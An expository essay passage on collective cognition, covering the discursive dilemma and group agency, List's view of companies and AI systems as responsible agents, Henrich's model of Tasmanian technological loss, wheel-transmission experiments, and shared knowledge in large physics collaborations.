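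Describing the team in psychological terms may not even be very useful. Graham Button, in *Book Review* (1997), admired Hutchins's account of navigation but argued that it would be just as convincing without any of the cognitive theory. This seems too harsh, since asking who has access to which information helped Seifert and Hutchins explain why some errors go undetected and others do not. But they needed only an account of how information moves between people, which is compatible with Ludwig's view that the people do all the thinking. Wringe defends group minds differently, arguing that someone who has to negotiate with an organisation may do well to treat it as an agent, even if its members' aims fully explain what it does. But that would be a good reason to treat organisations as agents even if they had no minds.

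On this evidence, distributed cognition is a good account of how a bridge team does its work, but the case that the team is a thinker separate from its members is weak. The team also lacks aims of its own. It works out where the ship is, while the officer in charge of the ship's movements decides where it should go, and the team would navigate just as carefully towards any other harbour. Some voting procedures produce settled group judgements that differ from those of the members, which would be harder for Rupert and Ludwig to explain away.

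## A committee with views its members do not hold

A court of three judges has to decide whether a defendant must pay damages for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagined the judges dividing like this:

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
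|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the three majorities contradict each other. If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant wins. If they vote on the first two questions and apply the law to settle the third, the defendant has to pay, although two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

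A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the workers vote on the conditions, the company gives up the pay rise for consistent reasons.

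Such conflicts don't require a contrived example. Suppose that 60 per cent of a large group accept each of two premises, and that people's views on the two are unrelated. Then only about 36 per cent accept both, so a majority accepts each premise but a majority rejects the conclusion.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that meets three conditions can guarantee that a group's views are complete, consistent and logically closed, meaning that they include whatever follows from them. The rule must work for any combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are complete, consistent and logically closed (universal domain). It must give every member's views the same weight (anonymity). And the group's answer to each proposition must depend only on the members' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition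 (systematicity). The theorem applies to groups of two or more people that consider two propositions, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction.

The court's votes are enough to prove the result for three people. Let $C$ mean that there was a contract and $B$ that the defendant broke it. Two judges accept $C$, two accept $B$, and two accept $\neg(C \wedge B)$, meaning that $C$ and $B$ are not both true. Since the three propositions have equal support, anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it is committed to both $C \wedge B$ and its denial. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept $C \wedge B$. But $C \wedge B$ implies $C$, which the court has not accepted.

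The proof extends to any larger odd number of members by adding them in pairs, one who accepts both $C$ and $B$ and one who rejects both. Each pair gives all three propositions one more supporter. An even number of members might split equally over $C \wedge B$, and the rule would then make the group accept both $C \wedge B$ and its denial, or neither. The argument does not depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule fails as well.

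A group can avoid inconsistent views only by giving something up. It can hope that its members' views fall into a pattern that makes majority voting consistent. This happens if an odd number of people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, because the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. But no group can count on this. It can also give one person the authority to settle conflicts, but then its members are no longer equal.

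Requiring a larger majority avoids contradictions but may leave questions unanswered. With $k$ propositions, the threshold must be more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes. For the court's three questions this means more than two thirds, so all three judges would have to agree on each answer, and the court could not decide any of the questions. The group could also tolerate contradictions, but a court that finds that a contract was broken and that nobody is liable gives the parties little guidance.

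The remaining option is to give up systematicity by voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion. Every member still has an equal vote, and the result is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent. But the group sometimes reaches a conclusion that a majority, or even all, of its members reject. The members must also agree on what counts as a premise, and someone who is certain that the defendant should not pay may prefer to start from that conclusion and reason backwards to the premises.

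Voting on premises is sometimes more accurate, too. Suppose that each judge is right about each premise with probability 0.7, independently, and that the defendant did break a valid contract. Three judges find the defendant liable with probability 0.61 if they vote on the premises, compared with 0.49 if they vote directly on liability. As the court grows, the first probability approaches 1, by Condorcet's theorem, while the second falls towards 0, because each judge has only a 49 per cent chance of accepting both premises. But if there was a valid contract and no breach, three judges are more likely to clear the defendant by voting directly (0.89) than by voting on the premises (0.83).

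### From the dilemma to group agents

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit argued that a group can be an agent in its own right if it keeps its views consistent. They accept that a group's attitudes supervene on, or are determined by, those of its members. But the group's view on one proposition can depend on its members' views on others. Imagine a second court in which Judges 1 and 2 both think there was a breach of the alleged terms but no valid contract, while Judge 3 again accepts both premises. Each judge has the same opinion on liability as in the first court. Yet if both courts vote on the premises, the first finds the defendant liable and the second does not.

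Another argument, from List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is that if the best explanations of a group's behaviour have to treat it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the first to bring about the second. Economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to them, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a strategic game. The argument does not apply to pedestrians on a street, or even to workers on strike, who act together without forming a group agent.

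The argument is more persuasive for organisations that last. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cutting other spending in September, a majority may oppose the cuts, but the party has to reconcile its answer with what it has already promised. A court's precedents and a company's charter can constrain decisions for decades. New directors take on offices with existing powers and duties, and have to honour contracts their predecessors signed. An organisation may still pursue the purpose in its charter after all its original members have left, including in ways that few of its current members would have chosen.

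Such an organisation comes closer to having its own aims than the ship's navigation team did, because an officer told the team where to go. The organisation's founders chose its original purpose, but that purpose can now guide it without being any member's personal goal.

### Votes, rules and useful fictions

A sceptic can reply that the judges' votes on the contract and the breach, together with the rule for deducing liability, fully explain the first court's ruling. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) argue that List and Pettit need an extra premise, that we can explain a group's decisions through its members only if the group satisfies systematicity, and they see no good reason to accept it. They also examined how a powerful international regulatory board makes its judgements, and argued that each of the theorem's conditions can fail there in ways that individuals'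 actions easily explain.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) points out that a group's belief might still depend on its members' attitudes to the same proposition, if those attitudes are weaker than belief. For instance, Judges 1 and 2 might think the defendant is not liable but be willing to accept liability as the court's ruling.

These objections seem right if the claim is that nobody could explain the group through its members even in principle. In places, though, List and Pettit's claim is more modest. Alexander and Morley note that List and Pettit call the autonomy of groups "epistemological rather than ontological", and stress how hard it would be to predict, persuade or challenge a group by thinking only about individuals. For example, a supplier with an unpaid bill writes to the company and cites the contract, without finding out what each director thinks. Alexander and Morley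 reply that this makes explaining the group through its members difficult, not impossible.

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts that a group's views can differ from its members' but argues that the members stay in control. Whoever decides whether the court votes on the premises or only on liability can decide the case. Members can also vote insincerely. If Judge 1 cares most about clearing the defendant, Judge 1 can deny that there was a contract, so that the majorities on the premises no longer imply liability. Social choice theorems show that people can manipulate nearly every procedure short of dictatorship by setting the agenda or voting insincerely.

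Moen concludes that a group's belief is a fiction, though often a useful one. It can serve as shorthand, give a decision legitimacy, or simplify matters enough to help predict what a state will do. Hobbes treated an assembly as speaking through its majority, but the discursive dilemma shows that the majority's positions can contradict each other. Moen sees this as a reason to pay more attention to how members vote rather than to assume that the group has a mind.

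Moen also gives an example, adapted here to the court, in which treating the group as an agent hides the reasons for its decision. All three judges believe that there was a contract, but Judges 1 and 2 think the defendant kept to it. Since they do not know how the others will vote on the breach, both deny the contract as a precaution. The court then rules that there was no contract, although every judge believes there was one. If we treat the court as a single agent, it seems to have missed obvious evidence, but the judges' motives easily explain the ruling.

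This is a good warning against relying on the group level alone. But we sometimes have to look inside people too, such as when a brain injury stops someone from noticing what is in front of them, and we do not conclude that they have no beliefs. The possibility of manipulation is not evidence that it happened, since an honest vote may produce the same ruling as a strategic one. Moen's stronger point is that judges, unlike neurons, act strategically, which supports Rupert's case for explaining a group through its members' intentions.

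A simpler objection is that the members still do all the judging, as Ludwig would argue about the navigation team. The worker-owned company is a hard case for this view because none of its members judged the pay sacrifice worthwhile. The company reached that conclusion by a step that none of them took. However, a clerk with a tally sheet could complete that step. The average of a crowd's guesses can also be a number that nobody guessed, and we don't say the crowd believes it.

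The better reply is that the company, unlike an average, uses its conclusion. It buys the guard, records its reasons and has to keep later decisions consistent with them, even if every worker still thinks the purchase was a mistake. List defines belief only by the role a state plays in guiding action, so on his definition it is reasonable to say that the company has a belief. Someone who thinks belief requires more than this can accept the same facts and call the company's belief a fiction. The discursive dilemma therefore supports group agency in a fairly thin sense, and it gives no reason to think that the company has a point of view or experiences anything.

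### Companies and AI systems as agents

List's definition of an agent does not mention brains, so it can cover machines as well as organisations. List describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. Companies and AI systems both take in information from different sources, have to keep their representations reasonably consistent, and act in ways that we can often predict by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List thinks that success in predicting a system this way is evidence that it is an agent, but does not make it one.

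A company differs from an AI system in that it is made up of people, and its attitudes depend on theirs at any given moment. Engineers build an AI system and influence how it behaves, but its states do not consist of their attitudes. List therefore thinks we can show that an AI system's agency is distinct from its makers' without an impossibility theorem.

List's main reason for the comparison is responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was very sloppy and had terrible safety procedures, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that holding the company itself responsible can sometimes close it. An AI system could create a similar gap if it caused serious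 harm even though its makers and operators had all been careful.

A responsible agent must be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control what it does. Wanting to blame something is not enough to make it responsible, as List points out with the example of a hurricane. He thinks that some companies meet these conditions, partly through their compliance departments and ethics committees, and that an AI system could meet them in principle, though he did not think those of 2021 did. However, a company may respond to moral reasons only because its members do, and an AI system has no human members to supply this ability. List answers that a different mechanism could supply it.

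List proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible. For autonomous AI systems, either the system or its legal representatives would have to meet this condition. As a fallback, owners or operators could be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault. None of this would excuse the people who design, authorise or operate such systems, just as treating a company as a legal person does not excuse its directors. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability cannot fill responsibility gaps alone. That seems right about blame, since an insurer that pays for a crash has done nothing wrong, although the payment does help the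 victims.

List distinguishes the rights an agent needs to do its job from those it is owed for its own sake. A university has rights to own buildings and sign contracts because these help it to serve people. AI systems might one day receive limited rights on the same basis, if that benefited humans or other beings that matter in themselves. List holds that rights of the second kind require consciousness, or at least the potential for it. He argues that neither companies nor the AI systems of 2021 met this condition, because they lacked the dense internal feedback found in mammalian brains. His argument relies on the disputed theory of consciousness from which phi comes. He thinks it unlikely that any company could be reorganised to meet the condition, but does not rule it out for future AI systems with more brain-like hardware.

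## Tasmania's lost tools and the growth of technology

Most technology developed without the kind of procedure that courts and companies use to make decisions. Most of the people who improved the kayak, for example, never met. Derex (2026) describes in *Cumulative Culture* how innovations build up over generations into things that no single person could have invented. Researchers compare this process, called cumulative culture, to a ratchet, because a useful change tends to survive once other people have learned it. But societies can also lose useful skills, and the best-known example is Tasmania.

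### What disappeared

People reached Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot across a land bridge. Rising seas flooded the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving a strait 200 kilometres wide. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that the Tasmanians whom Europeans met in the eighteenth century had only about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest technology of any society known at the time. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

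Earlier Tasmanians seem to have had skills that later ones lacked. They were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, but 15 in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear around 3,500 years ago. Fish had probably once supplied a fifth of the islanders' meat, but fish bones disappear by about 3,800 years ago. When Europeans later hauled in large catches, Tasmanians were surprised and refused to eat any. They wore wallaby skins slung over their shoulders and rubbed grease on their bare skin, while people on the southern mainland had snug possum-skin cloaks. Tasmanian stone tools did become somewhat finer, though.

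Everett Bassett has disputed some of this evidence, suggesting that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, though Henrich points out that seal bones continue in later layers and fish bones do not. Henrich also lists boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers as things that Tasmanians "lost, or never developed", and regards losing a tool and never developing it as equally puzzling. But the difference matters, because a society may fail to invent something through bad luck, whereas it loses a useful skill only if it stops passing it on.

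### How a population could lose a skill

Henrich's explanation begins with the fact that apprentices usually end up somewhat worse than the person they copy. Suppose that $N$ people all try to copy the most skilled person in their population. Average skill $\bar{z}$ then changes for two reasons. It rises because everyone copies the best person instead of an average one, and it falls because they copy imperfectly:

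$$\Delta \bar{z} = (z_{\text{best}} - \bar{z}) + (\text{average copying error})$$

Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. If its peak is at $m$ and its spread is $\beta$, its mean is $m + 0.577\beta$, and the chance that one person's skill is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x-m)/\beta})$. The best of $N$ people is below $x$ only if all of them are, so we raise that chance to the power $N$:

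$$\left[\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-m)/\beta}\right)\right]^N = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-m-\beta \ln N)/\beta}\right)$$

This is the same curve moved up by $\beta \ln N$, so the best person is on average $\beta \ln N$ above the mean. For the copying error, the peak of the curve is $\alpha$ below the skill of the person copied, which makes the average error $-\alpha + 0.577\beta$. Adding the two gives

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

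Skill therefore declines if the population is smaller than

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta \,-\, 0.577}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how far a typical learner falls short of the person being copied, and it is large for crafts with many steps that are hard to work out by watching. $\beta$ measures how much learners' results vary. Variation helps because all improvement in the model comes from the rare learner who, through luck or experiment, surpasses the person being copied. $N$ is the number of people who learn a skill from one another, which is smaller than the whole population. Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians, leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 1,000. Leaving out older people, who rarely take up new practices, reduces the number to 800.

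If $\alpha/\beta$ is 7, the critical number is about 616 people, and roughly one learner in 1,100 does better than the person copied. If it is 9, the critical number is about 4,550, and roughly one learner in 8,100 does better. The table shows how much average skill changes per generation, in units of $\beta$.

| People learning from each other | Easier skill ($\alpha/\beta = 7$) | Harder skill ($\alpha/\beta = 9$) |
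|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | −0.13 |
| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.09 |

When the sea cut Tasmanians off from the mainland, $N$ fell. A fall from 5,000 to 1,000 would slow progress in the easier skill but cause the harder one to decline, which could explain why stone tools improved while other things vanished. (Henrich's own example starts from 4,000 and describes a small gain in the harder skill, but the formula gives a small loss.) The decline ends when people settle for techniques that are easier to copy, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one.

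Henrich's model also explains why lost skills might not come back. A gifted person can reinvent a difficult tool many times, but after each reinvention, later generations make it a little worse until it disappears again. If small populations lost tools only by chance, somebody would probably have reinvented fishing gear within 4,000 years, and others would have taken it up.

The numbers are only illustrations, since Henrich had no measurements of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for any real craft. He hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them. Population size enters the model through a logarithm, so doubling it adds only $0.69\beta$ per generation. Population size therefore matters a great deal near the threshold but rather little elsewhere.

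### Did Tasmanians lose the difficult skills?

Other researchers have argued that Tasmanians did not need the missing tools. One archaeologist proposed that grease may protect people from the weather better than clothing does, and the anthropologist Dwight Read argued that Tasmanian technology was adequate for its setting. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who also lived on a cold, windy coast and hunted seals. The Fuegians used grease too, but they also had sewn capes, moccasins, nets, harpoons and bows. One of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools to make. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

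The comparison makes it hard to believe that such equipment is useless on a cold coast. It is much weaker evidence that population size explains the difference, because two places can differ in many other ways.

A more damaging objection comes from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), who argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefacts we know Tasmanians stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long afterwards, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining ochre and performing elaborate songs and dances. These skills are all harder to learn, so they should have been lost first if the model were right.

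Henrich could reply that the difficult skill was sewing warm clothes, and that people stopped making the bone points when they no longer sewed. Studies of wear on similar tools give this some support. But skins rot, so archaeologists must infer the clothes largely from the bone tools. The two sides also disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy canoes, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes towed by swimming alongside. The evidence from Tasmania seems too limited to establish that isolation caused a general loss of complex technology, though Derex still cites Tasmania as a well-known example in 2026.

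The model's assumptions are also open to question. Vaesen and colleagues point to field studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had shown that if people only sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents, change is slower but the critical population stays the same. The effect of population size disappears, however, if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common. If they copy at random, it appears only within a certain range of population sizes. A population that loses skill also has options other than simpler tools. If a village's catch with nets falls from 100 fish a day to 90, its people might practise more, trade for food or accept the smaller catch.

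Researchers also define "complex" differently. Henrich measures complexity by how hard a skill is to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defines it by how much a technology's parts depend on each other, and finds that population size then matters much less.

### The collective brain

Even if Henrich was wrong about Tasmania, larger and better-connected populations might still be more inventive. In 2016 Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich developed this idea into the thesis of the collective brain. They argued that innovation depends on how many people a society has, how well connected they are, how faithfully they copy one another, and how much their ideas and practices vary. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later statement of the thesis, argues that an innovation needs a particular innovator "no more than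 our thoughts require a specific neuron".

This comes close to the claim that people are components of a larger intelligence, but the comparison supports that claim less than it seems to. If one person had not made a given improvement, another plausibly would have. But a hospital can also do without any particular surgeon, even though surgeons perform the operations. Similarly, a replaceable innovator can still do far more thinking than a neuron does.

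More connection is not always better, because if everyone in a group sees the first good solution, they may all adopt it and abandon other approaches that could later have been combined with it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of laboratory work, reports that culture accumulates more readily in groups that are larger or only partly connected. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (2025) describes a simulation in which new tools spread mainly within families. After 150 rounds, the agents' tools had reached the eighth stage of development, compared with the third when pairs of inventors kept new tools to themselves.

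### Counting people and tools

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the effect of population size on technology, using records of fishing tools from ten Pacific island societies in the early period of contact with Europeans. Larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but just over five times as many kinds of tool, so if the effect is real, the number of kinds grows much more slowly than the population.

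Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two of them, Kline and Boyd's and one of 45 food-producing societies, supported an effect of population size. Four of the others found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out. But *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which examined 40 groups, again favoured population size. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent in the number of their parts, and risk had no significant additional effect.

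On the whole, the hypothesis works better for people who farm or herd than for hunter-gatherers, which makes it harder to apply to the Tasmanians, who were hunter-gatherers. Larger farming societies also tend to have specialists, such as full-time carpenters, who can master difficult techniques through extra practice even if they have few others to learn from. Better tools can also let a society feed more people, so we can't tell from a correlation between population and tools which came first. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* models this feedback, with dense populations accumulating culture that then supports denser populations.

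Henrich and eight colleagues, including Boyd and Derex, defended their approach in the same journal later in 2016. Their best available reply is that $N$ is hard to observe. A census of one language group leaves out neighbours its members learn from and includes people who never meet. Mobile hunter-gatherers may learn from many more people than their group's size suggests, so a study that uses group size could miss a real effect. This is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any mismatch could be due to unrecorded contacts.

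Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who can learn from whom. In 2013 Derex and colleagues asked 366 male students, in groups of two to 16, to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game. They reported that larger groups lost less knowledge and made more improvements. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* links these results to the growth of tools in larger communities. However, Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex's team disputed this conclusion in a published reply.

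A later experiment with paper planes also went against the hypothesis. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that planes flew further over the experimental generations when each person saw one predecessor's work, but not when people saw the work of two or four. The larger groups had better planes available to copy, but an exploratory analysis suggested that participants could not keep so many designs in mind and so copied less selectively. In Henrich's model, an extra person to learn from can only help, because learners find the best one without effort. Real learners have limited attention, and whether they benefit from a larger group depends on whether they can tell what is worth copying.

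### A wheel that improved

Selective copying may not require much understanding. In an experiment published in 2019, Derex and three colleagues gave French students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each. The students had to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Two things determine the wheel's speed. Weights close to the axle make it easier to turn, and moving the top weight further out shifts the balance off centre, which gives it a better start.

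The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and then passed on the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next person. Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour at the end of the first person's turn to about 146 at the end of the fifth's, with a maximum of around 154. Afterwards each student was shown ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair was faster. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last ones 4.5, so the students' understanding apparently hadn't improved along with the wheels.

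In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels were no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, and students who inherited such a theory learned more about that factor and less about the other.

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues noted that the test let students answer "no difference" between two wheels, though this was never correct. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between the wheels would have averaged five correct answers, more than the students did. Osiurak's team built a copy of the apparatus and wrote new tests without that option, and this time understanding improved along with speed.

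In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a third team (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) ran the task with 90 people in Gothenburg and scored their written theories as well as their test answers. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Test scores were related to neither the quality of the theories nor the speed of the wheels. The team concluded that the original test was flawed, because it asked people who had practised building wheels to compare pictures of wheels.

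These results undermine the claim that the students learned nothing about the wheel. But they do not show that understanding caused the improvement, since a person who inherits a fast wheel has a good example to build a theory from. In Gothenburg, people also inherited theories, so several people might have contributed to a good theory near the end of a chain.

The original students' chains improved quickly partly because each member already had sensible ideas about how wheels behave. The weights could be arranged in 20,736 ways, yet each chain tried only 25. Olivier Morin, a cognitive scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, observed that the students avoided changes that would have made both factors worse, and that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. Derex's team accepts that reasoning plays some role.

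A more recent experiment shows how inherited ideas can help or mislead. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, gave 160 people one of four theories about the wheel and another 40 no theory. After five attempts, none of the 40 had worked out the correct theory, while 45 per cent of those given it still held it. But 30 per cent of those given a misleading theory ended up repeating it. All groups tried about the same number of arrangements, but people given a theory mostly tried ones that fitted it.

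The same thing can happen in engineering. Early designers of jet engines attached the turbine blades so close to the disc that the disc overheated. Derex and colleagues report that it took almost a decade to solve the problem by moving the attachment point. Until then, engineers used a heavy, expensive steel that could stand the heat. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without knowing why it works will struggle to adapt it if their materials run out or their surroundings change. Copying alone can preserve and refine a good design, but it is less clear that it could produce a jet engine. Derex now calls it an open question whether cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning or merely benefits from it.

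### Improvement without a decision

Henrich's model has no equivalent of the quorum at a nest site, which marks the point at which a honeybee swarm makes its choice. People look for someone skilled to copy because they want better spears or warmer clothes for themselves, and the population's average skill rises or falls as a result. With 1,000 people and the harder skill in the table, average skill falls by $1.52\beta$ in a generation, which is about the typical difference between two neighbours. A population could lose a craft this way without anyone deciding to give it up, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

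Cumulative culture is more impressive than a crowd's estimate or a market price. It has produced medicines, boats and languages that no member could have invented alone, and it works only because people learn from each other. But it is hard to find aims that belong to the whole. Bee colonies have something like aims because natural selection acts on whole colonies. In cumulative culture, selection acts mainly on designs, which survive because individuals find them useful or at least worth copying. Societies with poor technology can die out too, which would make them more like colonies, but if Henrich is right about the fishing, Tasmanians survived without it for nearly 4,000 years.

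There is good reason to compare cumulative culture with learning rather than with choosing. As a defender of the collective brain might point out, learning in an ordinary brain often involves no decision either. A child learns to ride a bicycle through many small corrections and could not explain most of them. But the child can then decide where to ride, while a population that has learned to build canoes has no comparable way to decide where to take them unless it also has something like a council. In that case the council, rather than the process that produced the canoes, makes the decision.

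## A physics paper with 5,000 authors: who creates and holds knowledge

Scientists who publish together have to agree on what they have found, unlike canoe builders, who can improve a design over centuries without agreeing on anything. In May 2015 two teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle they had discovered three years earlier. *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) put it at 125.09 GeV, about 133 times the mass of a proton, with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV. The paper had 5,154 authors. According to Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015), only nine of its 33 pages are about the experiment, and the rest list the contributors, because the teams see no fair way to divide the credit.

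The two teams, ATLAS and CMS, built and run separate detectors. One way to find the mass is to look for Higgs bosons that have decayed into two photons. If the photons have energies $E_1$ and $E_2$ and fly apart at an angle $\theta$, the mass of the particle they came from, in the same units, is

$$m = \sqrt{2E_1E_2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

If a detector reads every photon energy 1 per cent too high, the measured mass of the Higgs boson also comes out 1 per cent too high, an error of 1.25 GeV, which is five times the published uncertainty. So the physicists who calculate the mass depend on colleagues who calibrate the detector. Those colleagues check it against the mass of the Z boson, which an earlier generation at CERN measured with a different accelerator. Other people designed the magnets, or wrote the software that selects, within a fraction of a second, which collisions to keep.

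Each team also measured the mass a second way, from decays into four electrons or muons. The four results, in GeV, were:

| Team | Two photons | Four electrons or muons |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 126.02 ± 0.51 | 124.51 ± 0.52 |
| CMS | 124.70 ± 0.34 | 125.59 ± 0.45 |

A simple way to combine them is to weight each result $m_i$ by its precision, so that a result with half the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ counts four times as much:

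$$\hat{m} = \frac{\sum_i m_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

This gives 125.11 ± 0.22. The teams' own calculation was much more elaborate and allowed for errors the measurements might share, but it gave nearly the same answer. Averaging helps here for the same reason it helped with the guesses about Galton's ox: the errors are partly independent. Using two separately designed detectors makes that independence more likely.

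### Vouching for work you cannot check

Nobody could have checked all of this alone. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes the same problem in a Stanford experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. The report had 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about another 50. The physicists then split into five groups by location and went through more than two million pictures to find 47 charm events. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Even a very patient person could not have done the experiment alone, because Bugg expected a better technique to overtake it within three years.

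The philosopher Hardwig asked who knows the result in such a case. Suppose Ana knows that the detector measures photon energies correctly, and Ben knows that the software keeps the right collisions. Cara understands neither job, but she trusts them both and calculates the mass. Nobody has all the evidence. If this means that nobody knows the mass, then much of modern science is not knowledge, which Hardwig thought an unattractive view. Otherwise, either Cara knows the mass without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community knows it, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know".

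Hardwig left the choice to his readers, though he suggested that many would find it easier to accept that a community knows, because this preserves the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. But Cara's position is less strange than he made it seem. He argued that her reasons for trusting Ana are not evidence about the detector, since the case for the calibration is no stronger after Cara learns that Ana has tested it. That is true for someone who has already seen Ana's tests, but Cara hasn't. Suppose she thinks the calibration is equally likely to be good or bad, and that Ana's verdict is right 95 per cent of the time. When Ana reports that the calibration is good, Cara should raise her probability that it is from 50 to 95 per cent. This suggests that her reasons for trusting Ana are evidence about the detector.

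Hardwig anticipated the objection and replied that most of his argument requires only that Cara's reasons depend on Ana's, which they clearly do. If Ana faked her tests, Cara's confidence is worthless, however carefully she did her own part. Hardwig thought this was one reason fraud horrifies other scientists.

Saying that the community knows also raises a difficulty, because if no member has put all the evidence together, it is unclear in what sense the community has it, beyond each piece being held by somebody. "We know the mass" might work like Ludwig's "We lifted a piano", which describes something people did together without implying an extra agent.

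### Ideas and the heads they occur in

Much of the disagreement about who creates knowledge comes from treating having an idea, testing it, storing it and knowing it as the same thing. Testing can be collective, as the Higgs measurement shows. The idea of the Higgs boson came from far fewer people. In 1964 six physicists, in three separate groups, proposed the mechanism that the particle belongs to. Peter Higgs worked alone, but other people's judgement still affected his paper. After a journal rejected it, he added a passage pointing out that the theory implied a new particle.

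The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon took the individualist view in *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (1989), writing that "all learning takes place inside individual human heads". On his account, an organisation learns only when its members learn or when it takes on new members with knowledge it lacked. He warned against saying that an organisation knows something without specifying where in the organisation that knowledge is held. For example, a company whose salespeople know what customers want can still design the wrong product if nobody tells the engineers.

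Simon's position was more moderate than that sentence suggests. He accepted that organisations also store knowledge in files and computers, and that what people learn at work depends heavily on what their colleagues already know. He described an experiment in which two groups of five share information to solve a problem. In one group everyone must communicate through a coordinator, while in the other the members sit in a circle and communicate only with their two neighbours. After both groups have practised a lot, the experimenter lets everyone communicate freely, then swaps members between the groups one pair at a time. Simon predicted that each group would keep its habits even after all its original members had moved to the other group. He believed that someone had run this experiment, but he could not find the results.

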